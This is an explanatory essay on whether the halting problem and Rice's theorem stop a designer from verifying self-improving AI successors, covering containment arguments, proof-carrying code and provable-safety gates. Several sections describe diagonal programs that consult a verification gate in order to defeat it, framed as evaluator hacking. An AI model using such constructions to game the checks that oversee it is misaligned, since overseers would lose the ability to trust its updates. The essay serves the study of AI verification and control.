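# Does undecidability stop a designer from predicting the program it builds?

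## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out?

The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop, and no mechanical procedure can answer this for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every other question about what programs do. Both results are narrower than their reputation suggests. Their exact content determines whether some writers are right to conclude that a self-improving system could never verify the programs it builds to succeed it.

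In this theory, a program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out step by step, with no limit on time or memory. Real computers have limited memory, but this helps with prediction less than one might hope. Because a program is a text, another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. A program halts on an input if it eventually finishes. A yes/no question about programs is decidable if a single procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every program, and undecidable if no such procedure exists.

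### The diagonal program

Suppose someone offers a procedure `halts(p, x)` and claims that it always finishes, returning "yes" when program `p` halts on input `x` and "no" when it does not. Anyone who holds that procedure can write a short program around it:

```
define contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) == "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Given a program `p`, `contrary` uses `halts(p, p)` to predict whether `p` would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Suppose `contrary` is run on its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns "no", `contrary` stops at once, so the prediction is wrong either way. If `halts` never returns an answer, the claim still fails, because `halts` does not always finish.

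A program that consults a predictor about itself and then does the opposite is called a diagonal program. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. `contrary` differs from each program at the square where that program takes its own text as input, and those squares form the table's diagonal.

The recipe works against any candidate for `halts`, so every candidate gives a wrong answer, or never answers, on at least one program. It does not produce a single program that defeats every candidate. If a particular `halts` returns "no" for its `contrary`, then `contrary` stops, as anyone who runs it can see. A second predictor could easily be right about that program, but it would fail on its own `contrary`.

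Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, qualify the credit that textbooks usually give Alan Turing for this result. The machines in Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) print endless strings of digits and run forever by design, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis's 1958 book supplied the name "halting problem". Turing did prove that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu show that this printing problem and the halting problem can easily be converted into each other. Changing a machine to stop when it prints the symbol turns a printing question into a halting question, and changing a program to print a new symbol just before it halts does the reverse.

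### From halting to everything else

The printing problem is already close to a question with practical weight: will this program ever call the delete function, the one that erases files? Suppose a procedure `calls_delete(t)` always finished and was always right. Take any program `p` and any input `x`, and write this:

```
define t():
    run p on x, ignoring any call that p makes to delete
    delete()
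```

`t` calls delete exactly when `p` halts on `x`, because it reaches its last line only if `p` finishes. So `calls_delete(t)` would decide whether `p` halts on `x`. No procedure can do that for every `p` and `x`, so `calls_delete` cannot exist. Nobody has to run `t`, because the argument needs only its text, which a simple editing program could produce. The clause about ignoring calls is needed because `p` might call delete and still run forever.

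This kind of argument, called a reduction, turns each instance of a problem known to be undecidable into an instance of the new problem. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same reduction, with an arbitrary property in place of the delete function.

The theorem covers semantic properties, those that depend only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) puts the definition in one line. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes, and $\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_f$ when two programs give the same result on every input, counting "runs forever" as a result. Then $P$ is semantic if

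$$\forall e, f:\ \varphi_e \simeq \varphi_f \Rightarrow (P(e) \Leftrightarrow P(f)).$$

"Ever calls delete" is a semantic property if we count a program's calls as part of its output. "Contains the word delete" is not semantic, because two programs can behave identically even if only one has the word in a comment. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

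For the proof, let `idle` be a program that loops forever and does nothing else. Suppose `idle` lacks the property $P$. Since $P$ is non-trivial, some program `b` has it. Given `p` and `x`, we can write a program `t` that takes an input `y`, runs `p` on `x`, discards the output, and then runs `b` on `y`. If `p` halts on `x`, `t` computes exactly what `b` computes, so it has $P$. If `p` does not halt on `x`, `t` behaves like `idle`, so it lacks $P$. A decider for $P$ would therefore decide halting. If `idle` has $P$, the same argument works with a `b` that lacks it and the answers swapped.

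Readers can easily underestimate how widely Rice's theorem applies. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) proves it for a small programming language and gives the example of deciding whether a program leaves a certain part of the memory untouched, which matters for security. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs list. He concluded that no general method can get any information about such a set from the program that lists it, but granted that special methods will exist for particular functions.

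Predicting a program's behavior can be undecidable even when the program is guaranteed to halt. Suppose a program takes a number $n$, runs `p` on `x` for $n$ steps, calls delete if `p` has finished by then, and stops. This program halts on every input, but it calls delete for some $n$ exactly when `p` halts on `x`, so deciding whether it ever calls delete is as hard as deciding whether `p` halts on `x`. Rice proved the general version and noted that it holds even for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those computable by programs in which the length of every loop is fixed before the loop begins.

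Rice's theorem applies whatever the program is for. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI models. The paper assumes a judge function, a program that returns true or false for each pair of input and output. A verifier must then decide whether a model's outputs always pass. A model can defeat the verifier by containing it, running it on the model's own code, and misbehaving exactly when the verdict is "aligned", just as `contrary` defeats `halts`. The paper stresses the word "arbitrary", because the theorem concerns a verifier that must work for any model.

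### What the theorems leave open

The two theorems rule out a single procedure that always finishes and is always right about every program. Weakening any of these requirements makes some procedure possible, though not always a useful one.

An analyzer is a procedure that reads a program and returns yes, no or unknown about one of its properties, such as "never calls delete". It is sound if it returns yes only for programs that have the property, and complete if it returns yes for every program that has it. An analyzer can be sound but useless if it always returns unknown, or complete but useless if it always returns yes. By Rice's theorem, no analyzer for "never calls delete" can be sound, complete and certain to finish.

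Most of the practical interest is in giving up completeness. If a language offers no way to reach the delete function except an explicit call, a crude but sound analyzer can approve any program whose text contains no such call and answer "unknown" for the rest. It answers "unknown" even when the only call can never run because it depends on a test that always fails, such as `if 1 == 2`. Type systems also give up completeness when they check, before a program runs, that it never does something like add a number to a name. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites the slogan that well-typed programs do not go wrong, and adds that this is also true of some programs that are not well-typed. It also describes a looser practice, half-jokingly called "soundy", in which the makers of an analyzer accept a few known gaps in soundness so that it can handle large programs.

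Any sound analyzer of this kind that always finishes will fail to certify some harmless program as harmless. Its maker can improve it by adding that program to a list of special cases, but the new version will still miss others, so no such analyzer is the best possible.

A method that is allowed to run forever on some programs can confirm every case in which a program calls delete, but no general method can confirm every case in which a program never does. A program can list those that call delete by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, writing down each one that has called delete so far. Every program that ever calls delete eventually appears on the list. A set whose members some program can list in this way is computably enumerable. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, uses the same procedure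 to list the programs that halt. No program can list exactly the programs that never call delete. If one could, running the two listings side by side and waiting for a given program to appear on one of them would decide whether it ever calls delete, which no general method can do.

Other questions fall outside the theorems. You can tell whether a program's text contains a certain word, or is shorter than a thousand lines, by reading it. You can tell whether a program calls delete within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that long. The same question about all inputs is also decidable, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in a million steps, which leaves a finite, though very large, number of cases to check. Rice's theorem does not apply to these step-limited questions because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds.

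*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) extends Rice's theorem to traits such as moral behavior, but cautions that the theorem does not rule out a machine deciding whether a particular program has such a trait. Turing made a similar point in a 1936 footnote about machines that go on printing digits forever. No general process can determine whether a machine is one of these, but it is often possible to show that certain classes of machines are.

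### Machines with finite memory

Some cases of running forever are easy to detect. If a program returns to exactly the configuration it was in before, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, it will repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the difficulty of the halting problem therefore lies with runs that neither stop nor repeat. They imagine a program that looks for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13) and prints another digit each time it finds a new pair. The program never returns to an earlier configuration, because it keeps moving on to larger numbers. Nobody knows whether it prints digits forever, because nobody knows whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

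A physical computer cannot do that indefinitely. If it has $n$ bits of memory, counting everything in it that can change, it has $2^n$ possible states. A deterministic machine running without outside input must therefore halt or repeat a state within $2^n$ steps. A checker that counts steps can wait that long and then give the right answer. Strictly speaking, then, halting is decidable for every computer anyone has built, and so is the question about delete.

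This method is nearly useless in practice because there are too many possible states. Three hundred bits, fewer than forty bytes, have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. For a million bits, a tiny memory by current standards, the number of possible states is about 300,000 digits long. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers should aim at something like $2^{80}$, which they treat as tractable, but one processor running a billion steps a second would need some 38 million years to get through that many.

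They also argue that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, and that checking the bigger one takes one bigger still. The diagonal argument does show that the checker must be larger than what it checks. If the checker fitted inside with a little room to spare, somebody could build `contrary` around it. But the difference in memory can be modest, since a copy of the machine's state and a step counter take roughly $2n$ bits, so the real obstacle is time.

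Melo and colleagues also write that a guarantee of halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true of their own example, a neural network whose input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, because one could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs, though the time required again grows exponentially with $L$. It is not true when inputs can be of any length, as the program that runs `p` for $n$ steps shows.

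Many particular finite machines can be analyzed by a faster method than trying everything, but in the worst case the prospects are poor. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of and-, or- and not-gates, with no memory and no loops. Deciding whether any input makes such a circuit output 1 is called the satisfiability problem. Even for these simple devices, every known method takes exponential work in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method avoids it. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* belongs to a line of research, begun by Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan, that looks for counterparts of Rice's theorem for circuits. These theorems would concern the Boolean functions that circuits compute, rather than the behavior of programs, and how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. Questions that are undecidable for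 unlimited machines can thus have counterparts for finite ones that are decidable but take an impractical amount of computation. As with undecidability, this worst-case hardness applies to the whole class of circuits, and a given circuit may still be easy to analyze.

### Undecidable and unprovable

Logicians have used "undecidable" in two senses, which Poonen distinguishes and which arguments about the limits of verification often confuse. In the first sense, a single statement is undecidable if a given system of axioms proves neither it nor its negation. A clearer word for this is "independent" or "unprovable". In the second sense, which applies to halting and Rice's theorem, a family of yes/no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Turing warned readers in 1936 that his result was quite different from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which gave specific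 propositions that a particular system could neither prove nor refute.

A single question cannot be undecidable in the second sense. Suppose the question is whether one particular program ever calls delete. A procedure that always prints "yes" and a procedure that always prints "no" cover both possible answers, so one of them is correct. Finding out which one may be very hard, but that does not make the question undecidable.

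Undecidability also limits what can be proved about individual programs. Suppose a proof system has axioms that a program can list, proves only true statements about programs, and can express "program $p$ never calls delete". If the system could prove or refute that statement for every $p$, a machine could decide the question by generating all proofs until it found one that settled it. Rice's theorem rules this out, so for some programs the system has no proof either way. As Poonen notes, there must be infinitely many such programs, because the search procedure could handle a finite number of exceptions as special cases.

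If a program calls delete, the record of its run up to that call is a finite proof that it does, and any reasonable system can produce that proof. So if such a system can prove neither that a program calls delete nor that it doesn't, the program never calls delete.

Which programs a formal system can't settle depends on its axioms. A stronger system may settle a case that a weaker one can't, but it will have unprovable cases of its own. Turing wrote in 1936 that, as far as anyone knew, it might be possible to work out any number of individual answers about which machines print digits forever, but not by a uniform process. After enough answers, he said, finding more would require an essentially new method.

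## Does the limit apply to a program that its designer chose?

Turing's remark about individual answers suggests that people who build programs may still be able to predict some of them. A builder needs answers about particular programs and can choose which ones to ask about. This matters for a self-improving system, which has to evaluate its successor, the program that it builds or turns itself into. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed successor. Skeptics conclude from the theorems that nobody can build a trustworthy gate. The usual reply is that a gate only has to handle the programs its designer submits.

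### The skeptical argument

The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether people could contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, by letting it run only when it will do no harm. They do not discuss successors, but a system that builds something more capable than itself faces the same question. Combined with a separate worry about who checks the checker, the argument runs like this:

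1. Before running a successor, a careful system must establish that it will do no harm.
2. Establishing this means solving the "harming problem": given a program R and an input D, decide whether running R on D harms humans.
3. No procedure solves the harming problem for every R and D.
4. A highly capable successor can simulate any program, and its input is as complex as the state of the world, so the question about this one successor is as hard as the question about all programs.
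5. Verification tools work only on restricted classes of programs, and those classes are too narrow for the hard problems that people want such a system to solve.
6. A proof of harmlessness is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it, which needs a check of its own, and so on without end.
7. So nobody can be certain that a highly capable successor is harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove the claim about the harming problem by the same reduction that ruled out `calls_delete`. They replace the call to delete with an instruction `HarmHumans()`, which they assume the programming language contains. The proof is correct, and the disagreement is over what follows from it.

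The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence depends on the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program from its text. The assumption has some force, because if a program runs whatever text it receives, and `HarmHumans()` is among the available instructions, then no procedure can tell for every input whether the program will do harm. But a gate only has to decide whether the program could do harm on at least one input. This program plainly could, so the gate should reject it.

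The regress of checkers comes from Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. He argues that repeated checking raises the probability that a proof is correct but never brings it to 100 percent. He adds that the chain of verifiers typically ends in a single human, whose internal workings nobody can verify with current technology.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claiming that no algorithm can certify the safe behavior of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. The difference matters because, under the first claim, a designer can give up completeness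 and still have a useful gate.

Alfonseca and colleagues have moved somewhat closer to their critics. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of the same paper, called containment impossible in principle. The published version calls *total* containment impossible and notes that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable. It also allows for approximate solutions, though these would leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is true only of a procedure that must answer yes or no every time. If a sound analyzer may also answer "unknown", its only mistakes are rejections of harmless programs.

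### Does Rice's theorem cover these traits?

Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, disputes that Rice's theorem covers such questions. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, he treats a trait as any set of machines and notes that Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. He suggests that intelligence is not semantic, because speed is part of it. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, people might well have judged it less intelligent, even with the same answers. Fox therefore conjectures that every intelligent machine works within some time limit. That would put intelligence outside Rice's theorem, and Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to use the theorem, in another part of their paper, to show that no procedure can recognize intelligence.

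Fox seems to be right about that use of the theorem, if one accepts his conjecture. But this doesn't help a designer much, because a trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable, as he shows. For example, the earlier programs that run `p` on `x` for `n` steps all meet a reasonable time limit, yet whether they ever call delete is undecidable. His argument also doesn't affect the theorem about harm, because its proof uses the halting problem directly instead of Rice's theorem.

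### Every analyzer fails somewhere

A better reply accepts the theorems and looks closely at how they are worded. They establish that for every analyzer there is some program on which it fails. The skeptical argument needs something else, namely that there is some program on which every analyzer fails. In symbols, with $A$ for analyzers and $p$ for programs, the difference lies in the order of the two quantifiers:

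$$\forall A\ \exists p:\ A \text{ fails on } p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists p\ \forall A:\ A \text{ fails on } p.$$

Every predictor fails on some program, but it does not follow that a single program makes every predictor fail. Each predictor has its own `contrary`, which a different predictor may predict correctly. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Yampolskiy, who is not optimistic about controlling AI, observed in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

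The second statement is false if any procedure that always finishes counts as an analyzer. For any one program, either the procedure that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right. Any finite collection of programs also has an analyzer that is right about all of them. For ten programs, there are 1,024 possible lists of yes-or-no answers, and one of them is correct.

But a designer who has all 1,024 answer sheets knows no more about the ten programs than before. The designer needs a reason to believe a particular sheet, and requiring a reason restores part of the skeptic's argument.

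Suppose the designer trusts only analyzers that a certain proof system can prove sound. If one of them approves a program `p`, the record of its run and the proof of its soundness together amount to a proof in that system that `p` never calls delete. Whatever proof system the designer picks, some programs that never call delete have no such proof, so none of the trusted analyzers will approve them.

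Theorems about all programs don't settle the question about any particular one, but someone who has to judge a program that somebody else picked might still get stuck. The designer is in a better position because the designer can pick a program that comes with a proof.

### Looking for a program and a proof together

A certificate is a proof or other evidence, supplied with a program, that a simple checker can verify. Let `check(p, c)` return "valid" if `c` is a correct proof that `p` meets the specification, the precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The checker always finishes, because it only has to confirm that each line of a finite text follows from earlier lines by the permitted rules. A gate that accepts a program only when `check` returns "valid" is sound, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. It is not complete, because some programs that meet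 the specification have no proof.

Everything the gate still has to do is decidable. The hard part is now finding the pair of `p` and `c`. In principle a machine could find every such pair by checking all texts in order of length, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so in practice people have to write the program with its proof in mind.

It is worth seeing what happens when somebody aims a diagonal program at this gate. A program can get hold of its own text by a standard trick, so we can write:

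```
define spite(c):
    if check(text of spite, c) == "valid":
        delete()
    else:
        stop
```

The specification is "never calls delete". If some `c` were a valid proof that `spite` never calls delete, then running `spite` on that `c` would call delete, and the proof system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only true statements, no such `c` exists. In that case `spite` always takes the second branch and never calls delete. The gate rejects it, and the only loss is a harmless program that nobody had any use for. (This reasoning cannot itself serve as the missing certificate. It depends on the system's proving only true statements, and if the system could prove that about itself, it could prove that `spite` is harmless, which is exactly what it cannot do.)

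Melo and colleagues' adversary did more damage to their verifier because the verifier had to answer "aligned" or "misaligned" for every model. A gate that may withhold approval gives a diagonal program no verdict to contradict.

A small checker also makes the regress argument much weaker. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line Python proof checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics. Its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Somebody still has to trust those 300 lines, the machine that runs them and the people who read them, so Yampolskiy is right that certainty never reaches 100 percent. But the same doubt applies to every theorem in mathematics. The checker also stays the same size however large or clever the program is, so a more capable successor does not make the checker harder to inspect.

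### Where the reply comes from

The idea of writing only programs that one can prove correct is much older than the debate about superintelligence. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra observed that two programs for the same task can differ enormously in how easily a person can understand them. He proposed that programmers confine themselves to "intellectually manageable programs". A programming language can enforce some of the rules this requires, for example by leaving out the goto statement, which lets a program jump to any other point in its text. Other rules depend on the programmer's discipline, such as never writing a loop without proving that it ends and stating a relation that stays true each time it repeats.

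Dijkstra also warned against writing a program first and proving it correct afterwards, because this only adds to the programmer's work. He recommended deciding what a convincing proof would look like, then writing a program to fit it. The programmer is then searching by hand for a pair of program and certificate. Some people feared that a restriction to manageable programs was too severe, but he answered that any problem an algorithm can solve still has many realistic programs that are manageable. He gave no proof of this important claim. He also expected programmers to produce ambitious systems virtually free of bugs within the decade, at a few percent of the old cost, which did not happen.

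Dijkstra's programmer proves things for his own benefit, but George Necula showed in 1997 how a proof could also persuade a stranger. In his scheme, called proof-carrying code, the computer that will run a program has published safety rules, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys them. The computer checks the proof against the program text and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or what they intended. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules.

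A proof can be checked without trusting its supplier, which makes proofs attractive for controlling a self-improving system. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose that computers, including the chips that run AI models, refuse any code that lacks a proof of compliance. They expect AI systems to do the hard work of finding the proofs, since even a very intelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. They compare proof search to Go, where the number of possibilities is also exponential and machine learning succeeded. They also cite language-model systems that proved 56.5 percent of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 percent in 2022. People had already proved those theorems, so the figures are limited evidence that AI can find proofs about large new programs. Like Dijkstra, Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is often better to create the code and the proof together.

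They go too far when they write that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find a way in. `spite` has no proof of safety, but it also has no weakness. A gate has reason to refuse a program without a proof, but the lack of a proof is not always evidence of a flaw.

The reply reached a wider audience in 2021, after newspapers reported that mathematicians had shown superintelligence to be uncontrollable. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. The response compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It adds that a designer could build even a very capable AI so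 that it does not run arbitrary subprograms.

Their one-line program, which prints "I am not dangerous", can be written in any Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any program. Using such a language therefore does not make a particular program hard to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues miss this in their discussion of restricted classes, where they argue that verification techniques cannot help with superintelligence because its makers would write it in a Turing-complete language. They also make a more serious argument, that a system with powerful sensors takes in the state of the world as its input.

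### Building from proven parts

The proposals so far do not show how many programs a designer can choose from. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) addresses this question. It starts with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system built from these in a finite number of steps also has the property. Since there is no upper limit on the number of steps, the supply of proven systems is infinite.

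One example is the property "never calls delete". The starting parts might be instructions for arithmetic, reading input and printing. The operations might be doing one thing after another, choosing between two things based on a test, and repeating something in a loop. No part calls delete and no operation can introduce a call, so no program built this way will ever call delete. A machine can list all such programs in order of length, so the set of them is computably enumerable. The set of all programs that never call delete is not computably enumerable, so the list must leave some of them out, such as a program whose only call to delete depends on a test that always fails.

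Melo and colleagues describe their proven systems as a countable set. The set is useful because a designer can generate its members, each with a proof that follows from how it was built. Being countable is not what makes it useful, since the set of all programs is countable too.

Which operations are allowed depends on the property. A designer can allow loops if the property is "never calls delete", but not if it is "always finishes". Melo and colleagues stress this for AI agents. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always finishes its answer, but an agent that keeps calling the same model until it marks the task complete might never stop. They suggest adding a step counter or some other mechanism that forces the system into a final state. They also describe a filter that replaces any output a judge function rejects.

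The 2025 version adds that the argument supports Tegmark and Omohundro's approach of building safety in from the start. It acknowledges that it restates established theorems in the context of AI and makes no empirical contribution. It also acknowledges that a guarantee of halting does not make a system aligned, so the result is weaker than the title suggests. The construction shows that the set of proven systems is infinite, but that set could still consist entirely of programs that nobody wants. The construction therefore needs something like Dijkstra's claim that manageable programs are rich enough for real work.

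### Legal moves and good moves

Part of the skeptical argument's appeal comes from treating verification as a kind of forecasting. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the program and predict its harmful consequences. A chess engine, a program that plays chess, shows why this is wrong. Here is the part that picks a move:

```
define choose(position):
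    best = none
    for each move in legal_moves(position):
        if best == none or score(position, move) > score(position, best):
            best = move
    return best
```

To prove that the engine never plays an illegal move, we need an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. Here the invariant is that `best` is either `none` or a legal move at the start of each pass through the loop. It is true at first because `best` starts as `none`. Each pass either leaves `best` unchanged or sets it to a move from the list of legal moves, so if the invariant was true before the pass, it is still true afterwards. When the loop ends, `best` is therefore a legal move, unless there were no legal moves and the game is over.

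The proof covers every possible position and doesn't require running the engine or knowing anything about the opponent. It also doesn't depend on how `score` works. `score` could be ten lines long or a neural network with billions of parameters, and it could even run arbitrary programs, provided that it cannot directly change `best` or the position. If `score` sometimes ran forever, the engine would lose on time, but it still would not play an illegal move. The designer must still prove that `legal_moves` is correct, but the rules of chess fill only a few pages.

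Predicting which move the engine will play, however, generally requires running `score` or doing equivalent work. A person who could predict a strong engine's moves unaided could play as well as the engine. If a designer had to predict a successor in this sense to verify it, nobody could verify a program that was better at something than its designer.

The CSER paper makes a related concession that a program can be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice, and it treats this as a serious source of risk. The chess engine's moves can be unpredictable and still always be legal. But the invariant guarantees nothing outside the specification. An engine that always plays the first move on its list of legal moves also never breaks the rules, but it would lose to a beginner, so a proof that the new engine plays legally gives no reason to think that it plays better than the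 old one.

### When one program is an open problem

A skeptic can accept all of this and still object that a single program may be hard enough. Consider:

```
define search():
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    delete()
```

This program calls delete if and only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. Proving that these few lines never call delete would therefore prove the conjecture.

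Alfonseca and colleagues use a similar example, the busy beaver. Among the Turing machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols behind. When they published, people knew the answer only for machines with up to four states. The best known five-state machine left 4,098 symbols and took 47,176,870 steps. Some forty other five-state machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues use Tibor Radó's 1962 proof to explain what undecidability means here. For any given number of states, some procedure gives the right answer, but the procedures must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. They think it is reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine,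 with vastly more states, would be even harder to inspect.

These examples count against the remark in the CSER response that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody designed those forty machines to be difficult. People found them by going through all the five-state machines. But this limits what the examples can show about successors, because going through all the machines of a given size is how people find arbitrary programs.

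A program's size is also weak evidence that it is hard to predict. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, is far larger than a five-state machine, yet Tegmark and Omohundro cite it as a system that people built together with formal proofs of its properties, though they call the effort "gargantuan". A designer who followed Dijkstra's rules would not accept `search`, because its author cannot say whether the loop ends. A designer who only wants a program that looks for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture can leave out the last line.

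The objection is stronger when the difficulty comes from the environment, because the designer does not choose the environment. Imagine a program that sends the word "hello" to another computer and stops. The program itself is very easy to analyze. But suppose it is required never to cause any computer to erase its files, and the computer that receives "hello" responds by running `search`. Whether our program meets the requirement now depends on Goldbach's conjecture. If the recipient could be running any program, no general method will tell us whether sending "hello" is safe. Choosing a simple successor does not answer this version of the point about taking in the state of the world.

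A designer can instead choose a different specification. "Sends messages only to addresses on this list" concerns the program's own outputs, and a proof of it can hold in every environment, just as the chess engine plays legally against every opponent. However, the proof no longer covers what the recipients do. Alternatively, the designer can model the environment and prove that no harm occurs within the model, but that guarantee is only as good as the model. Tegmark and Omohundro largely take the first approach. They set aside requirements such as not driving humanity extinct and begin with ones that are easier to state, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

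Neither side defines harm precisely. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a judge function, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harm is an instruction in the programming language. If it were, a designer could leave that instruction out, and every program written in the language would be harmless.

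## Does the reply still hold when the program keeps rewriting itself?

A designer who picks one program can pick one that comes with a proof of its behavior. But in a self-improving system, the designer picks only the first version. Each version then writes the next, and nobody can read the later ones in advance. Two papers from 2026 argue that undecidability therefore limits prediction again when a program modifies itself. One is about the gate that evaluates each update, and the other is about whether a safe program stays safe when it rewrites itself.

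### An update that is good only if the gate rejects it

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate that takes the current program and a proposed successor, always stops, and returns "accept" or "reject". They ask whether such a gate can be both sound and complete, accepting a successor exactly when it scores higher than the current program. Their proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program stops and returns 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

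Suppose the current program returns 0, so that its score is 0, and someone proposes this successor:

```
define fickle(input):
    if gate(current, text of fickle) == "accept":
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

`fickle` obtains its own text by the same standard trick as `spite`, which a theorem of Kleene's guarantees will work in any general programming language. `fickle` always finishes because the gate does. If the gate accepts `fickle`, then `fickle` returns 0 and scores no higher than the current program, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement and is not sound. If the gate rejects `fickle`, then `fickle` returns 1 and scores higher, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete.

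The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Instead of using `return 0` and `return 1`, `fickle` runs the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts `fickle` and the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects `fickle`.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For a given current program, "scores higher than the current program" is an ordinary semantic property of the successor. They add an explicit program that defeats the gate by consulting it. They regard this as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which an AI system learns what its reviewer or test suite rewards and produces that instead of good work.

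As with `spite`, a sound gate rejects `fickle` and loses little by it. Once the gate has rejected it, `fickle` does exactly what the one-line program `return 1` does, and nothing in the theorem stops a sound gate from accepting `return 1`. In the general version, the lost improvement is just the better program with a pointless call to the gate in front of it. Anyone who has the better program can submit it without the call. (A gate that demands proofs also misses other improvements, infinitely many of them, and some of those may matter more.)

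Moser and colleagues also consider gates that seem harder to outwit:

- A gate might flip coins and be wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. But a machine could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more likely answer, which would give a gate that is never wrong, and no such gate exists.
- A designer might hide the gate's code. This makes `fickle` harder to write, but the gate still has a candidate on which it fails. A proposer may also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions.
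- A gate might change its behavior as it goes. Each state it can be in then has its own `fickle`.

All of this is correct, and all of it has the order of quantifiers that the skeptical argument stumbled on before: for every gate there is some candidate. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human, since a human is not a procedure of the kind they cover. They also lose their grip if the gate judges candidates only by what they do within a time limit. A gate that runs every candidate for up to a million steps itself takes more than a million steps, so a candidate with the gate inside it cannot finish in time and scores 0. (The time-limited score has a problem of its own, because it can go up while the true score goes down.)

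### Why searching for one good update fails too

Moser and colleagues prove in their second theorem that no general method can guarantee that a self-improving system will find a good update. The system needs only one, much as the designer in the earlier reply needs only one program with a proof. The theorem holds even though finding one good update sounds much easier than judging every possible update correctly.

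The setup has a generator, which produces a list of proposed successors, and a searcher, which reads the current program and the generator's code. The searcher must always finish and return either one proposal from the list or "none". It is sound if any proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it never returns "none" when the list contains an improvement. A searcher can be weakly complete even if it ignores most of the good proposals.

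To defeat a given searcher, they write a generator whose first proposal is the program below and whose every later proposal is a copy of the current program:

```
define first_proposal(input):
    if search(current, text of generator) == text of first_proposal:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

The searcher has three options:

- If it returns `first_proposal`, then `first_proposal` returns 0 and is no improvement, so the searcher is not sound.
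- If it returns a copy of the current program, that copy scores the same as the current program, so again the searcher is not sound.
- If it returns "none", then `first_proposal` returns 1. The list did contain an improvement, so the searcher is not weakly complete.
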